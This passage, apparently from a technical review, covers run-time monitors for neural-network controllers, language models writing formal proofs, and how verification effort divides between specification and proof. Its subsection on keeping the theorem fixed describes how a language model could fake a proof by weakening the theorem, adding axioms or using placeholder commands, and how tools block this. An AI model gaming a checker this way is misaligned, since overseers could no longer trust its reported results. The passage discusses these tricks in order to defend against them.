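Some researchers leave the network unverified and assume it may output anything at any moment. They verify a monitor and a simple fallback controller that can together overrule it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and design the rest of the system around that assumption.

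The idea predates modern neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and co-authors, and quote a later description of the architecture as "using simplicity to control complexity". Aviation engineers call the approach run-time assurance.

### One control period

In each control period, a Simplex system goes through these steps:

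1. The network reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a full period of that action.
3. If it could, the action goes to the plant. Otherwise, the fallback's action goes there instead.

For the braking car, the fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the guard from the control envelope. Suppose the car is 42 metres from the line at 20 metres per second, and the network outputs a command to accelerate. The guard requires 42.8 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes. If it keeps braking, it stops 2 metres before the line.

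The monitor has to check the next state as well as the present one. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, the car would be 39.99 metres from the line and need 40.8 metres to stop. A monitor that checked only the present state would detect the danger one period too late.

### Why retraining needs no new proof

The safety proof covers every action that passes the test, whatever produced it. It doesn't depend on the network's size, weights or neuron type, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without running a verifier. The proof also holds for a controller that keeps learning while it operates, a kind of controller that Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) consider difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a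 Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) builds on the same advantage by offering run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The complex function can be a commercial product whose source code nobody can inspect, and manufacturers can upgrade it after the first certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must instead meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed.

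Engineers still have to find and prove the envelope, by hand or with a tool such as CESAR, because the monitor's test is reliable only if the fallback is proved to work from every state the test lets through. If they have a learned certificate instead of a proved envelope, they can verify it piece by piece during operation. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks the certificate only over a short horizon ahead of the system, so it needs no advance preparation.

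The monitor's code must also be correct. A formula that is right for exact numbers can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds them. VeriPhy, a tool built around KeYmaera X, generates the monitor's executable code from the proved model, along with a proof that the machine arithmetic is sound.

### Shields and training

Full braking is often more drastic than necessary. At 42 metres from the line, the car could hold its speed for one more period, because it would then be 40 metres away and still have just enough room to stop. Many networks give each possible action a score. Justified Speculative Control (JSC) uses these scores to pick the highest-ranked action that passes the test, so the car would hold its speed if that action had the next-highest score.

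Researchers call this kind of restriction a shield, and they also use shields during reinforcement learning. A Simplex monitor overrules a finished controller without changing its weights, whereas a shield used during training changes what the network learns, because the network only tries actions the shield allows. This can prevent crashes during training, but Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that it also limits learning to options that engineers have already verified. The trained network has no guarantee of its own, so the shield has to stay in place after training unless someone verifies the network.

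Prebet and colleagues tested both kinds of protection on the first of their two highway networks, without retraining it. In 1,000 simulated runs where the car in front made an emergency stop, the unprotected network crashed 99.6% of the time and earned an average reward of 5.44. With either a VeriPhy-style monitor or JSC, it never crashed and earned an average of 16.47. JSC held the car's speed in 6.3% of time steps and the monitor never did, but their average rewards were the same.

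All the runs started in states from which the car could still avoid a crash. The researchers also wrote their monitor in Python, without VeriPhy's guarantees about the code. The experiment therefore supports the monitor's logic but doesn't test a fully verified implementation.

### A pendulum, a rover and a fighter jet

Nesti and colleagues built two physical systems. In the first, a small network balances a pendulum on a rotating arm and must act every 4 milliseconds. The monitor computes one number from the angles and speeds. As long as that number is below 1, the fallback can bring the pendulum back upright. If the number reaches 1, the fallback takes over.

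Computing this number took less than 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic took at most about 3. Getting the network's output, including communication, took up to 3,976 microseconds, almost the whole control period. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the output arrives late, a delay that a proof about the network's outputs wouldn't cover.

However, this monitor checks only the current state. The researchers left out predicting the next state because computing time was limited. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable states is cautious enough to make up for this, and the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. They also checked the estimate by sampling, which they acknowledge gives no absolute guarantee. So although a fast monitor is easy to build, fully proving one takes more work.

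Their second system is a rover that drives along a corridor. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. The researchers set these limits by experiment rather than by proof. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the limits took effect near the walls and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

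The network and the safety software ran on the same computer, isolated from each other by a hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual ones. Setting this up required specialist knowledge, and dividing the rover's sensors and ports between the two sides took several rounds of redesign. Some of the effort saved on verification therefore went into systems engineering.

Run-time assurance has also flown on full-sized aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits, but its calculations would be the same for a network. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the current state and records the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then blends the two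 commands:

*command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·fallback, where λ = exp(−β·h)*

If *β* is 1, a margin of 3 gives the fallback 5% of the control, a margin of 1 gives it 37%, and a margin of 0 gives it full control. The aircraft completed all 14 tests over five flights and stayed within its altitude limits and outside the restricted airspace. The g-forces exceeded their limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones.

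### What interventions cost

Overruling the network can make the system perform worse. Suppose the car's network keeps proposing acceleration from 42 metres. The monitor makes the car brake for 1.2 seconds, slowing it to 14 metres per second. It then allows 0.1 seconds of acceleration, which uses up almost all the spare distance, so the car has to brake nearly to a standstill. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and a controller that switches rapidly back and forth can become unstable.

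Engineers can prevent rapid switching by making it harder to return to the network than to leave it. In the pendulum, the fallback takes over when the number reaches 1, but the network regains control only when it falls below 0.1. Blending also avoids abrupt changes, but the F-16 still bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the fallback more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the lower altitude limit.

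Two drone studies show that a shield's interventions can help or harm the mission. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone succeeded in only 7 of 36 attempts at one type of mission without a shield, and in 19 or 20 with one. Across all mission types, the shield intervened an average of about seven times per mission. Updating the memory that the shield uses to keep the drone away from obstacles usually took under 3 milliseconds.

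*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measured how often an override ruined a mission that would otherwise have succeeded. When overrides were triggered at random in risky situations, the rate was about 47% for an ordinary network and between 24% and 38% for networks trained to expect interruptions. When overrides followed a fixed rule, one of these designs did no better than the ordinary network.

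The results are compatible because a shield helps a network that would often have failed without it, but can make a competent network perform worse if an override leaves it in a situation its training didn't cover. Retraining the network with interruptions can reduce this loss, and no new safety proof is needed because the monitor stays the same.

### Systems without a safe fallback

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and some systems have no action that is safe everywhere. In the highway model, for example, the fallback is to brake when the other car is ahead and to accelerate when it is behind. The proofs cover only one other car at a time, and the two fallbacks conflict when one car is close ahead and another is close behind.

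Nagarajan and colleagues describe how the aviation standard deals with such gaps. For every condition in which the complex function is meant to operate, the designer must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, the designer must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. Forbidding operation preserves the guarantee, but it could rule out the situations in which a neural network would be most useful.

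The monitor's safety proof also doesn't show that the task gets done. A car that brakes at every opportunity never crosses the line, but it makes little progress. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters mainly prevent collisions and keep the vehicle on the road. That framework also tests whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. Mitsch points to a separate kind of proof, which shows that a strategy reaches its goal or that some measure of progress keeps improving.

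### Wrong sensors and wrong models

If the car's distance sensor reads a metre too high, the monitor receives a reading of 43 metres when the true distance is 42, and it lets the car accelerate. Engineers can subtract the largest possible sensor error from the reading before the test, which raises the required reading to 43.8 metres. But this works only if they know the largest error, and it makes the monitor intervene more often.

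Using a different sensor for the monitor also helps, because if the network and monitor both depended on one camera, the same glare could disable both. The rover's network uses a camera to recognise the end of the course, but its monitor uses only a laser scanner, which measures distance directly and works in poor light. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception and has the learned part and the safety part cooperate.

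An inaccurate plant model is harder to correct. Guardrails treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind. ModelPlex can generate a second monitor that checks whether the plant is moving as the model predicts, and JSC normally applies its safety check only while it is. In the highway study, the simulator differed so much from the model that this rule would have switched JSC off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule and checked only whether the state satisfied the invariant.

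Verifying the network beforehand has these problems too, because the proof relies on the same model of the physics and also assumes accurate inputs. A monitor can at least compare current measurements with the model and raise an alarm when they stop matching.

### When to check the network as well

Prebet and colleagues see value in checking a network in advance because the network can then operate without a monitor, which matters when there is no obvious fallback. Checking can also find faults that simulation misses, as it did with their second highway network.

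The check can also protect performance. If the measurements are accurate and the state stays within the verified range, a network that meets the contract never outputs an action that the corresponding monitor would reject, so passengers never experience an unnecessary emergency stop. A few hours of computing seems worthwhile for a small network in a vehicle that will drive millions of kilometres. For a large network that changes every week, using the monitor alone is often more realistic.

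Engineers can combine a monitor with verification of the network. Mitsch suggests turning the monitor's formula into a score for how close each action comes to being unsafe, and adding that score to the training reward so that the network learns to stay within the limits. A verifier then searches for the regions where the network still fails, and the monitor protects the system there. If those regions are as small as in Teuber and colleagues' cruise control, the fallback will rarely have to act.

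## Letting language models write the proofs

Engineers need a proof about the physics whether they check a network in advance or rely on a monitor, and an expert has usually had to write it. Some researchers now want language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write these proofs.

The main argument for letting language models write the proofs is that nobody has to trust the model. A theorem prover checks each step against fixed rules and rejects any wrong step, whoever wrote it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) sums this up as "trust is free". A language model's confident mistakes can do harm elsewhere, but here they only waste computing time. It is still an open question whether the model can find a proof at all.

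Language models can often write the proofs for ordinary software. Kan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time from Iris, a framework for proving concurrent programs correct. The agent had up to 30 attempts at each lemma, and after each failed attempt the theorem prover Rocq reported which step had failed and what was still unproved. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules without help from an expert.

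Starting a new project would be harder. For Iris, people had already decided which lemmas to state and in what order, and the agent could build on the earlier ones. Iris is also a public library, so the model may have been trained on many of the original proofs.

### A proof loop for KeYmaera X

Proofs about physical systems are a more demanding test because few KeYmaera X proofs are available online for a model to learn from. In March 2026, Kabra and colleagues presented a pipeline that connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to this prover. The user supplies the theorem, and the pipeline then works as follows:

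1. GPT-5 analyses the problem. It lists who controls which action, which modes the system has and how a run typically unfolds.
2. It writes a proof script, using a guide to KeYmaera X's script language.
3. KeYmaera X runs the script. If the proof is complete, the pipeline stops.
4. Otherwise, GPT-5 summarises what it has learned from the failure and suggests what to try next. It then returns to step 2 with this summary.

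The researchers tested the pipeline on five problems, using the same general prompts for all five. In one, a train must stop in time even though its air brakes take a while to build up force. In another, a nuclear plant's coolant system must absorb enough heat without discharging too much coolant. The other three involve predator and prey populations, a chemical reaction that must not overheat, and a pair of coupled oscillators. Each proof must hold for unlimited time.

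KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none of the five theorems. GPT-5 proved all five when it received summaries of its earlier scripts and their results, but only two when it received the full list. Long lists of failed scripts contain little useful information, and the summaries condense it.

Each problem got two batches of four parallel runs. A batch ended when one run found a proof or when the four runs had cost $12 in total, so a problem could cost at most $24.

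| Problem | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant system | $6.90, 47 min | $5.80, 40 min |
| Train | $7.00, 44 min | $5.20, 31 min |
| Predators and prey | no proof, $12.00, 93 min | $3.60, 28 min |
| Chemical reaction | $2.00, 17 min | $3.70, 32 min |
| Coupled oscillators | $3.30, 27 min | $5.50, 41 min |

The coolant system problem once took an expert three days. That figure is anecdotal, but the difference is large enough that the pipeline would probably still come out faster in a more careful measurement.

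### How the predator-prey proof works

In this problem, a forest department must keep the number of prey *x* and predators *y* above certain minimums. It can release more animals, but only when it has funding, and it can't predict how long it will have to wait each time. Between releases, the populations follow

- prey: *dx/dt = a·x − b·x·y*
- predators: *dy/dt = d·x·y − g·y*

These equations have no simple solution, and the populations usually rise and fall in cycles. But at one point, *x = g/d* and *y = a/b*, neither population changes. For example, if *a* is 1, *b* is 0.1, *d* is 0.01 and *g* is 0.5, this point is 50 prey and 10 predators. Prey births and deaths are then both 50 per unit of time, and predator births and deaths are both 5.

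The department brings both populations to this equilibrium at the first opportunity. If there are 40 prey and 6 predators, it releases 10 prey and 4 predators. The populations then stay constant however long the next wait lasts. This strategy works if the equilibrium is at or above both minimums and neither population starts above its equilibrium value, since the department can add animals but not remove them.

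GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line script. The invariant is that each population lies between its minimum and its equilibrium value. The script gives the number of animals to release, *g/d − x* and *a/b − y*, and uses the rarely needed rule for differential equations to prove that the equilibrium doesn't move. It also includes a few steps that look pointless but work around a bug in KeYmaera X.

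### From proofs to control envelopes

The theorem in that example included the conditions under which the strategy works. Kabra and colleagues also built a version of the pipeline that has to find such conditions, along with the control envelope. It works backward from the end of a run and determines, for each part of the program, the states from which the controller can still succeed. Ordinary software handles simple assignments. For loops, differential equations and the controller's choices, GPT-5 generates a candidate condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks it.

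When a check fails, the guess may be wrong, or right but hard to prove. GPT-5 decides whether to start the full proof loop or to go back and replace an earlier guess. With a budget of $10 per problem, this pipeline found envelopes for four of the five problems. Without the proof loop and the option to go back, it found them for two. The coolant system was presumably the unsolved problem, since it used its whole budget.

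However, the user also gave GPT-5 a short description of the strategy. For the predator-prey problem, the strategy was to set the system to its equilibrium as soon as possible, which is the main insight behind the proof. The pipeline still had to work out the exact conditions and prove them, but the results don't show that it could have found all the strategies by itself.

### Guessing certificates

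Language models can also propose certificates, which otherwise come from an expert or a training loop. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 systems for testing this, 68 of which also need a controller. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found a valid barrier certificate for 41 of the 100 systems and ChatGPT-4o for 17.

The researchers then gave the models more support. Their software finds a similar system that it has already solved and shows the model that system's certificate as an example. It tests each new proposal on 5,000 sample states and, if the proposal passes, sends it to an SMT solver. If either check fails, the software tells the model which conditions the proposal violated, and the model tries again. With this support, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

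The remaining systems mostly combine trigonometric and exponential terms. The model sometimes found no suitable certificate, and the SMT solvers sometimes couldn't decide whether a proposed one was valid. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tackles the undecided cases by adding Lean. The tool, released in October 2026, uses GPT-5.6 to propose a certificate and, where necessary, a controller. Ordinary software then derives the conditions to prove. SMT solvers get 30 seconds for each condition they can handle. GPT-5.6 tries to write a Lean proof for any condition that the solvers can't handle or don't settle.

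One of their examples has two state variables:

- *dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀*
- *dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁*

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay more than 1 away from the point (2, 2). GPT-5.6 proposed the barrier function *h = 1 − x₁² − x₂²*, which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. It also proposed the controller *u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²)* and *u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)*. This leaves four conditions to prove:

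- Both control actions stay between −1 and 1.
- *h* is at least zero at every starting state.
- *h* is negative at every unsafe state.
- *h* is rising everywhere on the circle, so the system can't cross it from the inside.

SMT solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, which Z3 doesn't support. The solver dReal does, but it needs limits on the variables, and this problem has none. A third solver, cvc5, ran out of time.

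GPT-5.6 then wrote a Lean proof. Its first two attempts failed because of a wrong lemma name and a mistake in how it applied a lemma. The third succeeded. It rewrites the rate at which *h* changes as

*2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²*

On the circle, *x₁² + x₂² = 1*. The first two terms are then at least *x₁²* and *x₂²*, so their sum is at least 1. The third is at least −0.7, because *x₁x₂* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The last can't be negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The total is therefore at least 0.3, which proves that *h* is rising.

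### What Lean adds

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems. Given the same 81 certificates and 15 minutes for each condition, SMT solvers alone verified only 59. The other 22 all contain non-polynomial terms, such as cosines. Lean alone verified 64 of the 81 and averaged almost 10 minutes per certificate, compared with 4 seconds for the SMT solvers. Using Lean only where it seems necessary therefore saves a lot of time. In the full run, SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions and Lean proved 43.

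The prover's error messages also help a model repair failed proofs. Cao and colleagues collected 26 conditions for which the first Lean proof had failed. When they told GPT-5.6 only that the proof was wrong, it repaired one of the 26. With Lean's raw error messages it repaired 17, and with messages that also classified the error and suggested existing lemmas it repaired 21.

The researchers also compared LLM2Cert with five earlier tools, most of which train a neural network or a polynomial as the certificate. Fifty-one of the systems were within the scope of at least one of these tools. Together, the tools verified 19 under their own rules, which sometimes leave out the states nearest the target or allow small numerical errors. Only 11 of these results passed a check without such exceptions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 under the strict rules, but it failed on two that an earlier tool had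 solved.

Cao and colleagues' benchmark also suggests that the 90% success rate on BarrierBench overstates performance. They kept only 32 of BarrierBench's 100 systems. They removed 54 because the controller could cancel the difficult terms, or because the extra variables hardly interacted with the rest. Most of the other 14 they removed were close variants of systems they had kept. However, LLM2Cert solved eight of the ten systems that Taheri and colleagues' software had failed to solve.

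A failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Of the 24 systems that LLM2Cert left unresolved, ten ran out of time while GPT-5.6 was working on a Lean proof, and six never got a certificate that the software could read.

### Lessons from an operating system

The certificates in these benchmarks are short formulas. Larger projects need thousands of connected proofs, and the best-studied example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its original proof took about 20 person-years. In 2026, two groups tested small language models on seL4 proofs after training them on other proofs from the same project.

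*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest many possible next steps at each point in a proof. The theorem prover Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard the dead ends. This method proved 77.6% of the theorems, compared with 40.3% for Isabelle's strongest existing automation.

The system mostly succeeded on the easier theorems. It proved only about 20% of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, and the human proofs of the theorems it solved made up just 36.2% of the total proof lines. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, the method could save 71.1% of experts' effort if a person wrote the beginning of each proof and the system finished it. But they simulated the person's part by copying the opening lines of finished proofs, and someone working on a new theorem wouldn't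 know in advance which opening would work.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems with a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. They gave it the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of each theorem had used. In a new project, someone would first have to find the ones each proof needs.

Stronger models do better, but some program proofs remain difficult for them. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, November 2026) tested an agent on 280 hard lemmas about C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. The agent proved 60% of them, compared with 47% for the best earlier system, at about half the cost. This is well below the perfect score on Iris, but the two results are compatible because every Iris lemma in the core modules already had a human proof, whereas many of the C lemmas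 were generated automatically and some may be false.

Language models score much higher on mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that used Lean to solve 99.6% of miniF2F, a standard set of mathematics problems. They point out that proofs in large verification projects are usually longer and depend on many more project-specific definitions and lemmas.

### The network still needs its own check

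None of the control problems above contains a trained network. Their controllers are short formulas, such as *−x₁/(1 + x₁²)*, or rules about when to brake. GPT-5.6 could prove the fourth condition in the LLM2Cert example because it could rearrange the formula and bound each term separately. With a network of two layers of 64 neurons, the same condition would contain more than 4,000 weights, and no rearrangement would make their combined effect clear.

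A language model and a network verifier could divide the work instead. For the braking car, the language model would find the guard and write the KeYmaera X proof, and N³V would check the network against the resulting contract. Because retraining leaves the proof about the physics unchanged, language models save effort mainly when a team models a new physical system. They don't reduce the hours a verifier may need to check each network.

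Language models could also help write the proofs that connect the two parts, such as the long script that simplified the contract in Prebet and colleagues' highway study. They could rewrite finished proofs for another prover and repair old ones after a software update. These tasks suit a language model because the theorem is already fixed and the prover can check the result.

Engineers who want to keep their neural network may still find LLM2Cert's controllers useful. In the example above, the proposed controller keeps the system inside the circle whenever it starts there, so it could serve as a monitor's fallback once the engineers had also proved the monitor's test correct.

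A valid proof can still be of little use. For example, an envelope that only lets the car brake is easy to prove safe, but any useful network would fail the check. LLM2Cert doesn't maximize the size of its safe regions, so an engineer may have to ask for a better certificate.

### Training data, cost and luck

Scarce training data affects specialised provers most. When He and colleagues gave an seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both models recognised the project but misused one of its special commands and cited lemmas that don't exist. To address this, the researchers split the proofs of about 26,000 existing seL4 theorems into 182,000 single steps and trained a small model on them. Kabra and colleagues had far fewer examples for KeYmaera X, so they put instructions for the script language into the prompt. This worked on five problems, but they don't show how often it would work on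 a broader set.

The computing costs are low compared with an expert's salary. Kabra and colleagues spent $55 on both batches for all five problems. LLM2Cert took about 8 minutes for each system it verified. The system of He and colleagues found 58% of its proofs within 10 minutes, though a few very slow ones raised the average to 139 minutes.

Results can vary a lot between runs. For the predator-prey problem, all four runs in the first batch failed, but the second batch found a proof for less than a third of the cost. Zhang and colleagues' model proved 37% of the theorems with 5 attempts at each, and 52% with 256. Most of the gain came early, and going from 128 to 256 attempts added less than two percentage points.

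This randomness makes it hard to predict how long a proof will take, but it doesn't make the finished proof less reliable. The engineers need only one successful script, which they can save and recheck without the language model. Kabra and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to spell out individual steps instead of relying on KeYmaera X's automatic command, so that the script is more likely to keep working when the prover changes.

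### Keeping the theorem fixed

A theorem prover rejects false steps, but a language model could still produce a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For the braking car, it might add the assumption that the speed is zero, which makes the proof trivial. It could also add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof, or use a placeholder command that marks an unfinished proof as done.

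Simple software can block these shortcuts. ProofCoder's agent can edit only the proof script, not the theorem. Kan and colleagues' software rejects any edit that adds an axiom or a placeholder, and checks after each round that the agent hasn't changed or deleted a lemma. LLM2Cert locks the theorem and all its definitions before GPT-5.6 starts on the Lean proof. It then lists every axiom the proof depends on and accepts only Lean's three standard ones.

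The protection is weaker for steps that the theorem prover doesn't check itself. When an SMT solver proves a condition in LLM2Cert, Lean doesn't check the solver's reasoning. The predator-prey script likewise relies on Z3 for its arithmetic. Engineers have to trust the solver for these steps, just as they did when experts wrote the proofs.

Someone also has to confirm that the fixed theorem describes the right system and goal. Language models can draft specifications too, but a prover can't check whether a formula for "the car never crosses the line" measures distance from the front bumper or from the middle of the car.

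## How much of the work is proof and how much is specification

Even if a language model can write a proof for a few dollars, people still have to decide what to prove and describe the physical system correctly. Researchers disagree about how much of the work this is. Some think writing proof steps is the bottleneck, because few people can do it and even experts are slow. Others think specification and modelling require most of the human judgement, and will still do so when proofs cost nothing.

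### Two projects that counted people's time

Two older projects recorded their effort by task, and they point in opposite directions. Neither involved a neural network.

Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took far more work on proof than on specification. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), the abstract specification, which defines what the system should do, took about 4 person-months, and a more detailed version took another 3. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. The often-quoted total of 20 person-years includes about 9 for research, tools and libraries, much of which later projects can reuse. Excluding those 9 person-years, proof accounted for about 95% of the effort.

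*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) describes a NASA study of the autopilot in a simulated twin-engine airliner. The autopilot had no written requirements, so the team worked from federal regulations and pilot training manuals.

| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Finding the properties to prove | 0.25 |
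| Expressing them in terms of the model | 0.50 |
| Stating assumptions about the physics | 0.50 |
| Splitting proofs between components | 0.25 |
| Running the verification | 0.20 |
| Preparing a safety case | 0.50 |

Running the automatic verifier took 6% of the total. If splitting the proofs had also been free, the team would have saved only 14%.

The team spent its time on problems like interpreting the requirement that the guidance system must be able to climb at a defined rate, "limited by minimum and maximum engine performance". This could mean that the aircraft should climb more slowly when the engines can't reach the commanded rate, or that the requirement doesn't apply in that case. An aerospace expert had to choose. The team then reduced the requirement to something the software controls, which is that the autopilot must command the aircraft to pitch up if it is climbing too slowly.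 The team assumed that the aircraft would then climb faster, and experts confirmed this assumption, but nobody proved it.

The two projects differ mainly in their tools and in how much they tried to prove. The seL4 team wrote its proofs by hand in a theorem prover, while Brat and colleagues used an automatic tool and left the physics out of the proof. A more recent project with automatic tools also spent most of its time on specification. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports about two person-weeks of work for each of two controller modules from Scania trucks. Nearly all of that time went into writing specifications, even though engineers had already written the requirements in ordinary language.

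A neural-network controller with a proved control envelope falls between these cases, because it combines an expert's proof with an automatic check.

### What changes when language models do the proving

Recent tests on ordinary software support both views. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects. People supplied reviewed specifications, and the agents had to write the code and prove it correct in Lean. The best agent fully solved 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. The agents often tried to prove each specification separately when they needed a shared library of lemmas. So proof can remain a bottleneck even when people supply all the specifications.

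*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied specification by testing Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software issues described in ordinary language. The model resolved 85.0% of them unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. The faulty ones typically constrained only part of the required behaviour.

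The results are compatible because the tasks differ. A typical fix in Ma and colleagues' study changes two functions and 14 lines, so the proof is short and the main difficulty is working out what the user wants. The projects in Vero contain many connected modules, but their goals are already precise.

The trend still favours the specification view. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, which makes reviewing and testing specifications more important than before. *AuXSpec* (2026) makes the same argument about automating specification. Part of this shift happens simply because proof takes less time. If a team spends 10 days on specification and 30 on proof, specification is a quarter of the work. If a language model cuts the proof to 2 days, specification still takes 10 days but becomes five sixths of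 the work.

### Invariants belong to both sides

Much of the disagreement depends on how people classify invariants. Finding an invariant could count as specification, because it means deciding what to prove, or as proof, because the invariant's purpose is to help prove something else. In the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants and 20% into showing that the design matched the specification.

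For neural-network controllers, the same formula can be part of both the proof and the specification. In the braking-car example, *d ≥ v²/(2B)* is a step in the proof that the car never crosses the line. It then becomes part of the network contract, the specification given to the network verifier. An expert who spends three days finding such a formula could count that time as either proof or specification. A claim that specification takes most of the work therefore means little unless we know whether invariants and contracts count as specification.

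### What each measure misses

Person-time is the most direct measure of human effort, but it depends on the people's experience and the libraries they start with, and it is often a rough estimate. The seL4 team counted hours week by week only for some later tasks, and its figure of 11 person-years is a conservative estimate made afterwards. *VERDICT* (2026), which presents a tool that writes specifications for C programs, reports the share of proof goals that the software completed, because timing people as they finished the incomplete results was judged too expensive.

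In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) found that the number of lines of proof in each part of the seL4 project closely tracked the person-weeks spent on it. They also found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement involves, so twice as many definitions would mean a proof about four times as long. That pattern needed some correction for unnecessary detail in the statements. In a wider collection of about 200 proof projects, it held well for only about 50, most often those about software.

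These results come largely from one team using one prover, and they don't show how many hours the 1,200 lines of the vancomycin proof took. Line counts also stop tracking human effort once a language model writes the lines. Similarly, the 71.1% saving that He and colleagues estimated for seL4 counts the lines an expert no longer has to write, but the remaining lines may contain the difficult idea.

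Ratios can be even more misleading. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post on operating-system proofs, compares seL4 with CertiKOS, another verified system. seL4 has 19 lines of proof per line of code and CertiKOS has 15, so seL4 looks less efficient. But per line of specification, seL4 has 34 lines of proof and CertiKOS has 68.

A weak specification also makes the ratio of proof to code look better. Suppose a sorting program only has to return a list of the right length in increasing order. A program that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, whatever numbers it was given, would pass. A more useful specification would also require the output to contain the original numbers, each the right number of times. The verification would then look less efficient, because the proof would be longer and the code would be the same.

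People sometimes measure the effort of using automatic tools by counting settings and splits, which leaves out the time spent finding them, including failed runs. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes substantial effort just to install the tools, connect them to the network and get them running on the available computers. Competition tables list computing times in seconds and leave this work out.

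Hardly any studies measure the person-time spent verifying neural-network controllers, and none seems to give a full breakdown by task. Estimates of the split between proof and specification therefore rely on data from operating systems, conventional autopilots and ordinary software.

### When nobody can write the specification

Learned components make specification harder because engineers often use them when they have examples of good behaviour but no general rule for producing it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. A camera could in principle produce any arrangement of pixels, but only a tiny fraction of these look like a road.

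Specifications are easier to write for controllers because safety can often be stated as a condition on physical quantities. "The car stays on the road" is a short inequality about the car's position, even though nobody can fully define good driving. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, the engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties. One requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict. Such properties leave most of the network's behaviour unspecified, which is acceptable if the aim is to rule out disasters and leave the rest to training.

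Perception often has no such condition. Specifying a network that detects pedestrians would require a formula for which images contain one, and engineers who had that formula might not need the network. They often prove robustness instead, which means small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. But a network that misses a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered copy is still robust around that image. The navigation study adds that people usually prove robustness only around particular images, so the result gives no real guarantee for images the network has never seen.

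### From metres to normalised inputs

Even a clear physical condition has to reach the network in a form that a verifier can check. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between quantities with a physical meaning and the numbers inside a network the embedding gap. In the crosswind example, the contract in metres is

*|N + 2s′ − s| < 1.25*

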